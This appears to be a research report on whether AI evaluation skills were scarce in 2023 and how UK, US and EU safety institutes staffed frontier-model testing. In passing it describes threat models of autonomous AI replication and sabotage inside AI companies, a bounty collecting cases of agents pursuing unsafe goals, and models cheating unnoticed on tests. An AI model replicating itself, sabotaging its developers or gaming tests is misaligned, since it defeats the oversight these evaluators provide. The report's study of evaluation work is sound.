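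METR argued that a tenfold speedup in AI research would require close to full automation, because checking and understanding code often takes more than a tenth of the time it would take to write it. People who still review everything therefore can't work ten times faster, however quickly the AI writes.

A competent statistician could have produced the projection. The link between 20 hours and the danger is a judgement that METR supports with reasons but no measurement, and METR does not say what time horizon would be enough. The assessment also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR named sabotage inside AI companies as another possible route to disaster that it had not fully covered.

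This kind of argument works only while models are clearly too weak. METR's conflicting 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of the 20-hour limit, so the limit could no longer settle the question for the newest models.

### Biology and hacking had their own experts

For other threats, the people who knew the steps were mostly outside AI safety. The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI included specialists in chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity and nuclear risks as well as alignment researchers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a later study of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. To find out whether GPT-4 helped with tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, OpenAI randomly assigned some people in each group to use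 only the internet and the others to use GPT-4 as well.

The AI Security Institute likewise used PhD holders and people with equivalent professional experience to set its human baselines in biology and chemistry. It also confirmed in a laboratory that some of the procedures the models wrote were feasible. It grades hacking tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them. An alignment researcher could help connect the model to the test, but would usually have had to ask a virologist which step in a procedure was difficult.

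No comparable profession studied autonomous replication. Security specialists understood malicious software, and OpenAI traced the idea of self-replication back at least to the Morris worm of 1988. But a worm follows its programmer's instructions, and the new threat was a program that could earn money and change its plans. In early 2023, the people who had thought most about that threat were largely in the AI safety community.

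### Was the question hard, or merely neglected?

Threat modelling for autonomous AI may have been rare because hardly anyone else was interested in it. Computer security specialists routinely list an attacker's steps, and engineers routinely use fault trees. After ARC Evals published its work, others produced their own tests. Google DeepMind reported replication-related results for Gemini 1.0 in April 2024, and OpenAI did so for o1 that December, the same month as the Fudan paper. Pan and colleagues sorted the tasks in all these tests, including ARC Evals', under the same four milestones, from acquiring resources to starting the new agent. If the method had depended on deep tacit knowledge, it probably would not have spread so easily through papers.

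But following a published list is easier than drawing one up, and people who have spent years on a question have expertise even if nobody else was interested in it. They know which routes their colleagues have considered and why they rejected some. ARC Evals' decision to leave out theft of the weights is simple to explain, but a newcomer could easily have made theft the centre of the test. The Fudan group had ARC Evals' paper to work from and still claimed more than its own experiment supported.

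This expertise is hard to verify, though. No AI system is known to have carried out the full threat, so nobody can check whose threat model was right. Years of discussion among people who share the same assumptions may have made them more confident without making them more accurate. METR itself acknowledges widespread disagreement about how likely an AI takeover is. A fairer comparison, which nobody is known to have tried, would tell experienced security analysts only the harm, ask them to work out the steps leading to it, and have judges assess both groups' results without knowing who wrote them.

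On the available evidence, condition (b), that few people outside the safety community had the skill, holds better for threat modelling than for elicitation, but only for a narrow set of threats. It also concerns very few people. Thirteen people wrote the ARC Evals paper, and a government could use their work without employing them, as the UK's Taskforce did when it made ARC Evals a partner. Once a government had a threat model, it could give much of the task-building to ordinary software engineers.

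Condition (c), that others could not learn in time, depends on the deadline. AISI published RepliBench about two years after ARC Evals tested GPT-4, but some of that time was spent setting up the institute and building the tasks, so learning the skill may have taken much less than two years. A government that wanted a replication test in the summer of 2023 had almost no one else to turn to.

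## How long does it take an engineer to learn the work?

Either side of the dispute could quote *A Starter Guide For Evals*, which Apollo Research published in January 2024 for people who wanted to become evaluators. Apollo wrote that the field needs less background knowledge than many others, so newcomers can do useful work very early. But it also wrote that evaluators need a "feeling for the model", a sense of how it will react to different prompts and what it does well or badly. Apollo's staff often found this hard to write down or pass on to less experienced people.

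Apollo Research itself had had little time to acquire this feeling. It described itself as 18 months old in December 2024, so it was about seven months old when it published the guide, though its staff may have worked with language models before that.

### Manuals and practice

The guide recommends ways to learn most of the skills it names. Its advice suggests a rough split between skills people can learn from manuals and skills that take practice, though Apollo doesn't divide them this way itself.

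| Skill | Learned mainly from | What Apollo recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompting | Manuals | Published prompting guides |
| Evaluation software | Manuals | Inspect, evidently added after its release in May 2024 |
| Fine-tuning, including by reinforcement learning | Both | Tutorials, plus a feel for settings such as the learning rate |
| Scaffolding | Both | Two introductory texts, then building things |
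| Software engineering | Practice | Some books, but mostly experience |
| Feeling for the model | Practice | Playing with it and trying to get past its safeguards |
| Experimental design | Practice | Research projects, ideally under an experienced supervisor |
| Choosing what to measure | Practice | Sometimes weeks or months of thinking and tinkering |

Apollo thought mentors helped but that people could do good work without one. Marius Hobbhahn, who led the writing of the guide, said that Apollo's staff had made their fastest progress by interacting with models a lot, and he recommended this even to people fairly new to them. If that is right, the feeling for the model is a fairly accessible kind of tacit knowledge. The British laser builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser, whereas an engineer in 2023 could buy access to GPT-4 and start experimenting.

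In a later reading list, Apollo Research wrote that evaluators could make a lot of progress by tinkering, though other people's papers had saved its own team many months. It advised most evaluators to use the best public scaffold rather than spend much time improving one, since the AI companies probably had better agents. This advice was safer by then than it would have been in 2023, when popular public agents did worse than a plain loop.

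Job adverts give some idea of what experienced evaluators expected a recruit to learn after starting. In about autumn 2023, ARC Evals advertised for a *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, whose work would include improving scaffolds. The essential requirements were strong coding, good communication and the ability to pick up new skills quickly. Machine learning skills, an understanding of how language models "think" and ideas about alignment were only "nice-to-have". However, the job was mainly to build software for a team that already had people to judge the results.

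METR was less flexible about work on tests of whether AI could carry out AI research. It was developing these tests in 2024 and said the main bottleneck was a shortage of people with substantial experience of machine learning research. Such people take years to train, but many were general researchers and engineers at AI companies rather than members of the safety community.

### A week of lessons

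In mid-2023, an engineer looking for a course in testing would have found little. ARENA, a course that trains people for technical work in AI safety, ran from May to June that year. It covered neural networks, reinforcement learning, large-scale training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but listed no module on evaluations. By its fourth course, in 2024, ARENA included a week on evaluations.

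The people who took that module in June 2026 thought it was the easiest part of the course to learn alone. They estimated that reaching the same level by themselves would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning material. The module covered threat models, Inspect, and how to build agents and scaffolds. ARENA reports that participants' average confidence rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 in evaluations, and from 4.5 to 8.3 in building an agent.

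All of these figures come from surveys, and nobody appears to have tested whether the participants' evaluations were any good. Participants often complained that the exercises gave them little immediate feedback, and some wanted clearer guidance on what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one. People who can't yet tell the difference will struggle to estimate how long it would take to learn it, so 1.3 weeks is more believable as the time needed to learn to run a test than as the time needed to learn whether to trust the score.

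The 26 people who finished ARENA were also a select group, drawn from 571 applications. Twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. But only four had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, so a good engineer might have found the coding easier than most of them did.

Learning to do original research takes longer. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, including some from METR, Apollo and AISI. Its main programme lasts 12 weeks. In a review of its 2024 extension, MATS found that scholars had made progress in those weeks but were still far from publishable results. The extension now lasts six to 12 months, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Three months was evidently too short for these beginners to finish a convincing study, though fellows work on many subjects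 besides evaluations, and publishing a paper is harder than running a test.

### What newcomers produced

Finished work is better evidence of how quickly engineers learn than their confidence is. Apart's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* describes the shortest attempt on record, a weekend in March 2024 when METR and Apart, a hackathon organiser, invited the public to build tasks for testing AI agents. METR also ran a longer bounty for such tasks, which paid $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. METR had paid out more than $100,000 by the time it stopped taking entries in November 2024, enough at the standard rate for tasks that would take a professional about 330 hours in total. It then looked for contractors to build tasks instead. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for the change, so the change is weak evidence about the quality of the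 entries.

UK AISI opened a similar bounty that autumn for tests of autonomous abilities, and offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved performance. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development and £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, which implies 15 to 150 hours of work per task. It extended the first deadline because interest was higher than expected. The bounty shows that plenty of people were willing to try, and that AISI thought some outsiders might have scaffolds worth buying. But AISI does not seem to have published how many entries it accepted, so we can't tell from the bounty how many people could do the work.

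*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public call for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The organisers rewarded nine of the 295 submissions, or 3 per cent. This low rate is a reason not to treat a large number of entries as a large supply of skill. But it doesn't measure the share of engineers who can learn testing, since an entrant also had to find something worth reporting.

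The best record of how many weeks the work takes comes from Inspect Evals, a free library of tests that run on AISI's software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts of volunteers, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer planned how to turn a published test into working code, had the plan reviewed, wrote the code and submitted it with a report on the results. The volunteers checked each other's code in pairs.

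Individuals managed it at a similar speed. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, an engineer who had built iPhone software recounts adding a test of moral reasoning to the library in 2026. The maintainers accepted it within three weeks. It was his first project with Claude Code. He found the work similar to his old job, but thought creating an evaluation was probably one of the easier tasks in the field.

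These volunteers had an advantage that a government tester lacks, because they were reproducing published tests. Abbas and colleagues expected their scores to fall within 5 per cent of the originals, so a larger gap was a sign that something was wrong. The volunteers also did little elicitation, because Abbas and colleagues chose to report models' scores without it to keep comparisons consistent. Volunteers had to read the logs when an agent solved nothing, in case the cause was an obvious fault, but nobody asked them to find out how much more a model could do.

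Even with these checks, faults got through. In September 2025, six AISI staff and two from CAISI gave the maintainers detailed feedback. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, users had run into tests that crashed and tests that failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or the model had cheated unnoticed, so users ended up repeating the checks themselves. Some of the faults probably came from the original researchers' code, which the maintainers called notoriously poor.

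### The people who gave up

Newcomers who find jobs as evaluators appear in reports and write about how they did it, while those who give up mostly go unrecorded. Suppose that 100 engineers set out to learn the work, 20 find jobs after six months and 80 drop out. Anyone who interviews only the 20 will conclude that learning the work takes six months. Counting all 80 as unable to learn would be just as wrong, because some will have run out of money or taken a better offer.

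Jay Bailey had three and a half years' experience as a software engineer and almost none in machine learning when he received a grant to retrain for AI safety work. His *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, which is unusual in describing his false starts, records five months of study at about 20 hours a week, or around 11 full-time weeks. By the end he had built a small language model architecture from scratch, reproduced published results on chain-of-thought prompting and won a place at MATS.

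In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey recounts that at MATS he and another scholar tested whether chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-3 better at deception, and wrote up the result within a day or two. He then spent most of 2023 on interpretability, which did not suit him. Apollo turned him down after several rounds, and the UK's Taskforce hired him late that year. He wrote the account partly so that readers would see more than the successes.

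Bailey took more than a year to move from ordinary software engineering to a government testing job, but he spent much of that time on mathematics and interpretability that few testers need. He would also count as a recruit from the safety community, which had taught him and paid for his training, although he had joined it only recently. Some of the people governments hired from that community may therefore have brought only a year or so of experience.

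Surveys of trainees still have the selection problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?* is based on a survey that 123 former fellows chose to answer, and it warns that successful and engaged alumni are heavily overrepresented.

It is also hard to predict who will learn quickly. According to *MATS fellow selection*, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted whether MATS admitted them, but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work. This may be partly because applicants with low scores rarely got in, so scores varied little among those who did. Still, all the information in the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings. A government that hired ten promising engineers in 2023 would probably have got some fast learners, but it wouldn't have known in advance which ones. Someone who had already done the work was a safer choice, even if many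 others could have learned it.

### A toolmaker at the AI Security Institute

Much of AISI's testing runs on Inspect, software developed by J.J. Allaire, who came from outside the field. Allaire founded RStudio, a company that makes programming tools for statisticians and data scientists. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, says that he developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since adopted it. The tester supplies the questions or tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way of scoring the results. Inspect runs the model's code in a sealed-off environment, retries after network errors and keeps a full log.

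Apollo Research already had its own software, developed over the previous year and used for tens of thousands of test runs. It tried Inspect for three months and then decided to build all its new evaluations with it. Apollo explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that Inspect covered its needs and already had extras such as web browsing. It also expected Allaire's team to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build. The team had impressed Apollo by answering complicated questions within hours and often adding features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

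Apollo switched partly for the software's quality and partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. Sharing tests had also been difficult when its partners used different software. But it was willing to spend weeks moving its old tests across and to give up control over the design. Specialists in AI safety are unlikely to have done that for software that was merely adequate.

So a very good engineer did not need a safety background to build a central part of the testing system early in AISI's existence. Allaire's case does not show how fast an ordinary recruit would learn, because he had spent years making tools for other programmers. He also worked inside an institute that was testing frontier models, with colleagues who could tell him what they needed.

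Inspect's users still have to make the research decisions, including what to measure, how much to spend on each attempt and whether to believe a low score. The default scaffold that gave Opus 4.7 its low GAIA score ran in Inspect without trouble. Apollo's starter guide also distinguishes working out what to measure from carrying out the test. It says that most early projects depended on getting simple or moderately hard tasks done quickly, which favours good engineers, but that the most important evidence might come from a few experiments that address exactly the right question.

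### From private know-how to public documents

AISI released Inspect to the public in May 2024, two months after METR published its guidelines on elicitation. Inspect Evals followed that November. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that agent benchmarks had been slow and complicated to set up, and that users could now run them with a single command. The library began with dozens of tests and had more than 200 by June 2026.

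Guidance on judgement came later than the software. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* dates the elicitation protocol to July 2025 and the study of transcripts to that October. By July 2026 the government evaluators' network, NAAIMES (2026), could refer readers to four documents on testing agents. UK AISI also points Inspect users to a plugin that teaches AI coding agents to monitor tests, read the logs and analyse the results.

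Testing on a large scale requires somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track and pay for calls to the companies' models, and enough computers. In June 2026, UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* described much of this work as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team" that attempted serious evaluation. AISI had spent two years building its own infrastructure.

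The two years can be read as evidence that the skills were scarce. But if every serious team built such a system without a manual, engineers could evidently work it out for themselves and mostly lacked time, although teams that tried and failed would again be missing from the count. By 2026 the government was also teaching specialists some of the work. The AI Security Institute had helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its tools for running untrusted code.

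The Playbook is mostly about infrastructure, so it saves a new team months of building but can't give it much intuition for how the model behaves. Evaluators still reported a shortage of people in 2026, after all of these documents had appeared.

### How long each skill takes

No study has measured how long engineers take to learn these skills. The ranges below are rough estimates for an able software or machine learning engineer who works full time and can use a current model. The figures for 2023 are more speculative.

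| Skill | Estimate for mid-2023 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing test correctly | 2 to 6 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Building a sound basic scaffold | 2 to 6 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Turning a published test into reliable code | 1 to 2 months | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Telling a fixable failure from a real limit | 2 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months |
| Designing a new test and defending what it means | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 12 months |

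The 2026 estimates for running tests and building scaffolds are based on ARENA's surveys, and the estimate for writing reliable code is based on the Inspect Evals volunteers. The estimate for designing new tests is based on MATS, where 12 weeks was too short and the extension adds another six to 12 months. The estimate for telling fixable failures from real limits has the least evidence, because no course or bounty seems to have measured that skill, even though the scarcity claim depends on it most. People learn several of these skills at once, so the total time is less than the sum of the estimates. An engineer who already trains language models would probably need close to the shortest time in each range.

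If these estimates are roughly right, engineers could have learned elicitation within a year, so condition (c), that others could not learn the work in time, fails for elicitation wherever a government had that long to prepare. The condition may well have held for a team of only newcomers who had to produce trustworthy results within three or four months, as the November 2023 summit approached. It held for longer where the government also needed new tests for threats that few people had studied. A mixed team could have moved much faster, because newcomers could have built scaffolds and run tests within weeks while one or two experienced people read the transcripts and decided which failures to believe.

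## Why did governments hire from labs and safety nonprofits in 2023?

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the UK's new AI taskforce in June 2023. It sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD in April to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report, on 7 September, that after 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. By its second report, on 30 October, the total had reached 150.

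Some of the early recruits had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. Others had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two safety nonprofits, or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic safety group. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, whose group at Cambridge works on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research. In October, Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms, joined from Humane Intelligence.

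Hogarth introduced none of these leaders as a specialist in elicitation. He didn't name most of the researchers under them, so it is unclear how many had built a scaffold.

### What the years of experience measure

Hogarth measured progress mainly by the team's combined years of "frontier AI" experience. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), he gave a total of 168 years for January 2024 and said the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers. If the total covers those 23 people, they averaged about 7.3 years each.

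The total must include a good deal of earlier machine learning research, because nobody in January 2024 had seven years' practice at testing models like GPT-4. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had not yet built the first GPT. Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind as a research director, had eight years in machine learning by Hogarth's count, including work on automated theorem proving.

An engineer who had spent the first half of 2023 building scaffolds for GPT-4 would have added half a year to the total years of experience. A researcher with a decade of work on other kinds of model might have added far more, though the engineer could have been the better tester. The total also doesn't show how the experience is spread, since one person with 20 years counts the same as ten people with two years each. Hogarth did not explain how he counted people like Gal, who kept his Oxford post.

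The figure shows that the government could attract established researchers quickly, but it is poor evidence that they had a testing skill others lacked.

### The eleven partners

The Taskforce had also brought in 11 outside organisations by the end of October. The table draws on the Taskforce's two reports and on CFOtech UK's description of three of the firms.

| Partner | Kind of organisation | Contribution |
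|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Safety nonprofit | Assessing risks just beyond the frontier |
| Redwood Research | Safety nonprofit | The same agenda |
| Apollo Research | Safety nonprofit | Loss of human control |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety nonprofit | Links to other scientists |
| RAND | Policy research nonprofit | The same agenda as ARC Evals |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity firm | Hacking risks |
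| Gryphon Scientific | Life sciences consultancy | Scientific expertise |
| Faculty | Applied AI firm | How far models could help a novice do harm |
| Advai | AI security firm | Finding weaknesses in AI systems |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Governance nonprofit | Tests of social effects |
| OpenMined | Software nonprofit | Infrastructure for safety research |

Only four of the 11 organisations were safety nonprofits. The Taskforce turned to ARC Evals and Apollo for loss of control, which few others had studied, and to commercial firms for hacking. It also asked Faculty to study how much models help a novice, which suggests it did not think that only the safety community could test them.

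An organisation's type doesn't always show its staff's backgrounds, though. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, specialises in checking safety-critical software, but she had earlier led the safety evaluation of the programming model Codex at OpenAI. She could count as a security expert, a lab recruit or both.

### Rare skill or rare willingness?

At least five things could explain why so many recruits came from labs and safety groups. They may have had a rare skill, or been unusually willing to take lower pay for work they believed in. The people hiring may already have known them. The labs may have trusted them with unreleased models. They may also have been able to start at once, without training. Several of these could be true, but only a rare skill would have made the recruits hard to replace no matter how much the government paid or how long it waited.

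The government's description of the field gives the skill explanation some support. In November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* noted that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work was done inside the top AI companies. It also proposed research into cases where evaluators underestimate what a system can do, so officials knew about this problem, called the elicitation gap, and regarded it as unsolved. But we can't tell from the number of organisations doing evaluations how many could have done them, particularly because the companies controlled access to the models.

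The most direct statement of what the Taskforce lacked is in Hogarth's second report, which said the hardest challenge had been "persuading leading AI researchers to join the government". Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the leading AI organisations also offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", Hogarth wrote.

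Hogarth evidently knew of researchers he wanted, but many of them preferred to stay where they were. This suggests that the shortage was of people willing to join the government, rather than of suitable candidates. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe had more reason than most to accept a government salary. Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to Perrigo (2024) in *Jade Leung*.

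Hogarth's statement, however, is about *leading* researchers. He did not report failing to hire competent engineers from banks or games studios, or finding that they could not do the work. If he was right to look only at leading researchers, there were few to begin with, and low pay made the scarcity worse. If not, he caused part of the difficulty himself by restricting his search.

The Taskforce's job adverts were less restrictive than his statement. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes one from October 2023 for a senior research engineer, who needed "excellent knowledge of training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying, and/or evaluating" current models. Because of the "and/or", an engineer who had only trained or deployed language models at an ordinary technology company could have qualified. The Taskforce also asked for people who "care deeply"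 about the long-term implications of their work, and this criterion of motivation favoured the safety community. In a second advert, for a senior software engineer, it asked for substantial experience of building software systems, with attention to scale, privacy and security.

Famous recruits also helped attract other applicants, which an unknown engineer with the same testing skill would not have done. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted the Taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". After the Taskforce hired Irving, Hogarth invited applications from researchers who would love to work with Irving, Leung and the other leaders. A government that can't match the labs' pay can offer good colleagues instead, and many of the best-known people in this field came from the labs' safety teams.

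### Who already knew whom

Critics saw the recruitment as the work of a small circle. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), based on an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens, traced links among the Taskforce's advisers, researchers and partners. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of the Taskforce's partner ARC Evals. Krueger had studied under Yoshua Bengio, another board member. Several of those involved had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. The article questioned whether these ties, and others with AI companies, would bias the government's priorities.

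The Taskforce was open about recruiting through personal networks. In its second report, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling their contacts to join. Such contacts probably affected who heard about the jobs and who believed they were worth taking.

But links like these are weak evidence of skill. In a field with a few hundred people, nearly any two experts will share a supervisor, funder or former employer, so an honest search for the best testers would have turned up many of the same ties. Personal contacts also helped candidates from outside the AI safety community. The company Faculty had supplied software and consulting to the UK government for almost a decade, including work on a COVID-19 early warning system, so officials who wanted a familiar partner could find one with no background in AI safety.

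### Did the labs insist on people they trusted?

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak secured a promise of model access before the Taskforce had much of a team. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street in May 2023, and each agreed to give the government access to new models before release. Sunak announced the deal in June. The companies' commitment therefore did not depend on who would later run the tests.

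The details took much longer. British officials first asked for the models' weights, which the companies regarded as their most valuable property and refused to hand over, and relations became strained. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it. An experienced tester might have told them beforehand that they didn't need the weights, which is a modest argument for involving one earlier.

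Both sides also worried about spying. The government did not want the companies to watch its tests, in case they adjusted their models to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not require testers to identify themselves, while the testers would not enter classified information. The companies probably did not care greatly which individuals handled their models, since they let testers work anonymously. They may still have trusted the institute more because they knew its leaders. Hogarth wrote that some supporters had used "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote the Taskforce's work.

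### The deadline

Speed is the explanation that is easiest to check, because the dates are public. A newcomer is useful from:

ready date = start + hiring time + learning time

The table below assumes a start in June 2023, when Hogarth arrived. The hiring and learning times are illustrative. Three to six months is roughly how long an able engineer would need to learn to run tests and judge failures, in line with the estimates given earlier for 2023.

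| Recruit | Hiring time | Learning time | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced tester | 2 months | None | August 2023 |
| Newcomer who learns fast | 2 months | 3 months | November 2023 |
| Newcomer who learns slowly | 2 months | 6 months | February 2024 |
| Newcomer who learns slowly, after slow hiring | 5 months | 6 months | May 2024 |

The UK held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Even a newcomer who learned fast would have been ready only as it opened, too late to prepare anything. Hogarth recalled that he and Rajkumar started hiring in July, which would make every date in the table a month later. To prepare for the summit, the Taskforce therefore needed staff or partners who already knew the work.

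The Taskforce needed its recruits for fairly limited work. It planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A demonstration succeeds if a model does something worrying once. Testers don't have to establish the most the model could do, so a falsely low score is hardly a danger. At the end of October, the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure the access to their models that they had promised in June.

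By 5 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun the more demanding work of testing models before release, with Google's Gemini Ultra among the early ones, according to TIME. A newcomer hired in August 2023 would have been ready by about then, though with little experience. The institute published its first results in May 2024. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five models that were already publicly available when the institute tested them that April. All but the last newcomer in the table would have been ready for those tests, and they could have spent the preceding months practising on public models.

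The calculation leaves out who would have taught the newcomers. The institute did become competent quickly, but it never tried a team made up only of newcomers. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) says that its technical team had more than 30 people and that its agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, the test of general assistants. The ranking is good evidence of scaffolding skill less than a year after Hogarth arrived, but nobody can tell how much of that skill came from the experienced recruits.

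The answer changes if the skills take longer to learn. If a newcomer needs 6 to 18 months to learn to design a new test and defend what its results mean, someone hired in August 2023 would have been ready between February 2024 and February 2025. Tests for loss of control required those skills, and the AI Safety Institute struggled to staff that work even with its contacts. In January 2024 it was still advertising for someone to lead its loss-of-control team, whose current work included autonomous replication. But it was also looking for someone to lead its hacking tests, and many professionals work in that field, so the vacancy alone doesn't prove that experts on loss of control were unusually rare.

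### The American institute

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that employs many measurement scientists. If testing frontier models was ordinary measurement, NIST should have been able to staff the work largely with its existing employees.

In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, as CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI’s Head of AI Safety* (2024) reported. Few people had more relevant experience, since he had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and then co-founded the centre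 whose staff tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication.

The government hired Christiano from the safety community to lead testing, but the leadership as a whole was more varied. Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer, and the other appointments announced with Christiano's covered vision, operations, international engagement and general advice.

Some NIST staff reportedly objected to Christiano's expected appointment. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* relied on at least two anonymous sources, who said that employees had threatened to resign. The employees worried that his association with effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process. Neither complaint was about his skill or whether someone already at NIST could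 have done the job better.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment, telling VentureBeat that he was "extremely qualified" for the tasks in President Biden's executive order, which included work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also argued that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring, and that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was new to NIST.

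The American institute stayed small, with about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, while its British counterpart had dozens of researchers and around £100 million (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentary from early 2025, describes the American staff as having "outstanding technical talent" and as being mostly people worried about catastrophic risks, but it gives no breakdown of their earlier jobs. With so few posts, a handful of motivated applicants could have filled the institute, however many able people never applied.

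Pay was less of an obstacle for the US government than for some others. Reuters reported in 2024 that federal agencies had received special powers to hire AI experts quickly, and that the Department of Homeland Security was offering AI specialists $143,000 a year. That was similar to private-sector pay for such posts, though far below what frontier labs paid their top researchers.

### Why Brussels hired more slowly

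The European Union's AI Office opened in 2024 and wanted to hire some of the same people as the British institute. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The British institute, about a year older, had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

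Low pay was part of the problem. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax, when technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. The British government could pay more than normal civil service rates. Reuters found senior posts at up to about $171,000, alongside a post on AI's societal impacts at no more than £47,000. Better pay probably helped the UK recruit, but anyone leaving a frontier lab for either employer would still have taken a large pay cut.

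The hiring processes differed more. Applications to the AI Office in Brussels took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could employ only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Hogarth told Transformer that the institute's founders had deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

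By some accounts, the skills were also scarce. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface called the pool of European AI talent very small, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described the expertise required as "very niche". But both were talking about people who also had the right citizenship and would move to Brussels, and those conditions would shrink the pool even if the work were easy to learn.

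The British institute recruited from the same field as the EU's AI Office but grew faster, which suggests that a shortage of skill wasn't the AI Office's main obstacle. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025. One specialist moved the other way, to the EU's safety unit. The comparison is imperfect because the UK started earlier, had about twice the initial funding and offered research jobs in London, while the AI Office had a law to enforce. Still, rules and delays explain more of the difference between the two than a shortage of skill does.

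Italy's data protection agency had a similar experience on a smaller scale. After it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it tried to hire four AI experts, but a dozen candidates dropped out over issues including pay. The agency was not testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so its case offers little evidence about elicitation, but it had trouble getting candidates to take the job, not finding them.

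### Was there a general shortage of AI talent?

People were complaining about a shortage of AI talent before frontier testing began. Tech Brew's *The perceived AI “talent gap” may not be so big or urgent* (April 2021) summarised a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that found little evidence of a massive, urgent gap in AI skills. Training was expanding to meet demand for software developers and data scientists, and any shortage was probably confined to a few highly specialised jobs, such as research scientist.

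In remarks that CSET reproduces, the economist David Autor said that every hot new field sets off a scramble for experts, but most AI tools don't take years to learn. Training more surgeons or nuclear engineers, by contrast, takes five to ten years.

The Taskforce had vacancies for software engineers and for people to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. Software engineering is a large occupation, and CSET thought the supply of workers would keep up with demand. The people deciding what to test were closer to the specialised researchers who, CSET acknowledged, might be scarce. But CSET's report came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone had a job testing frontier models, so it can't show how many people could have done that work in 2023.

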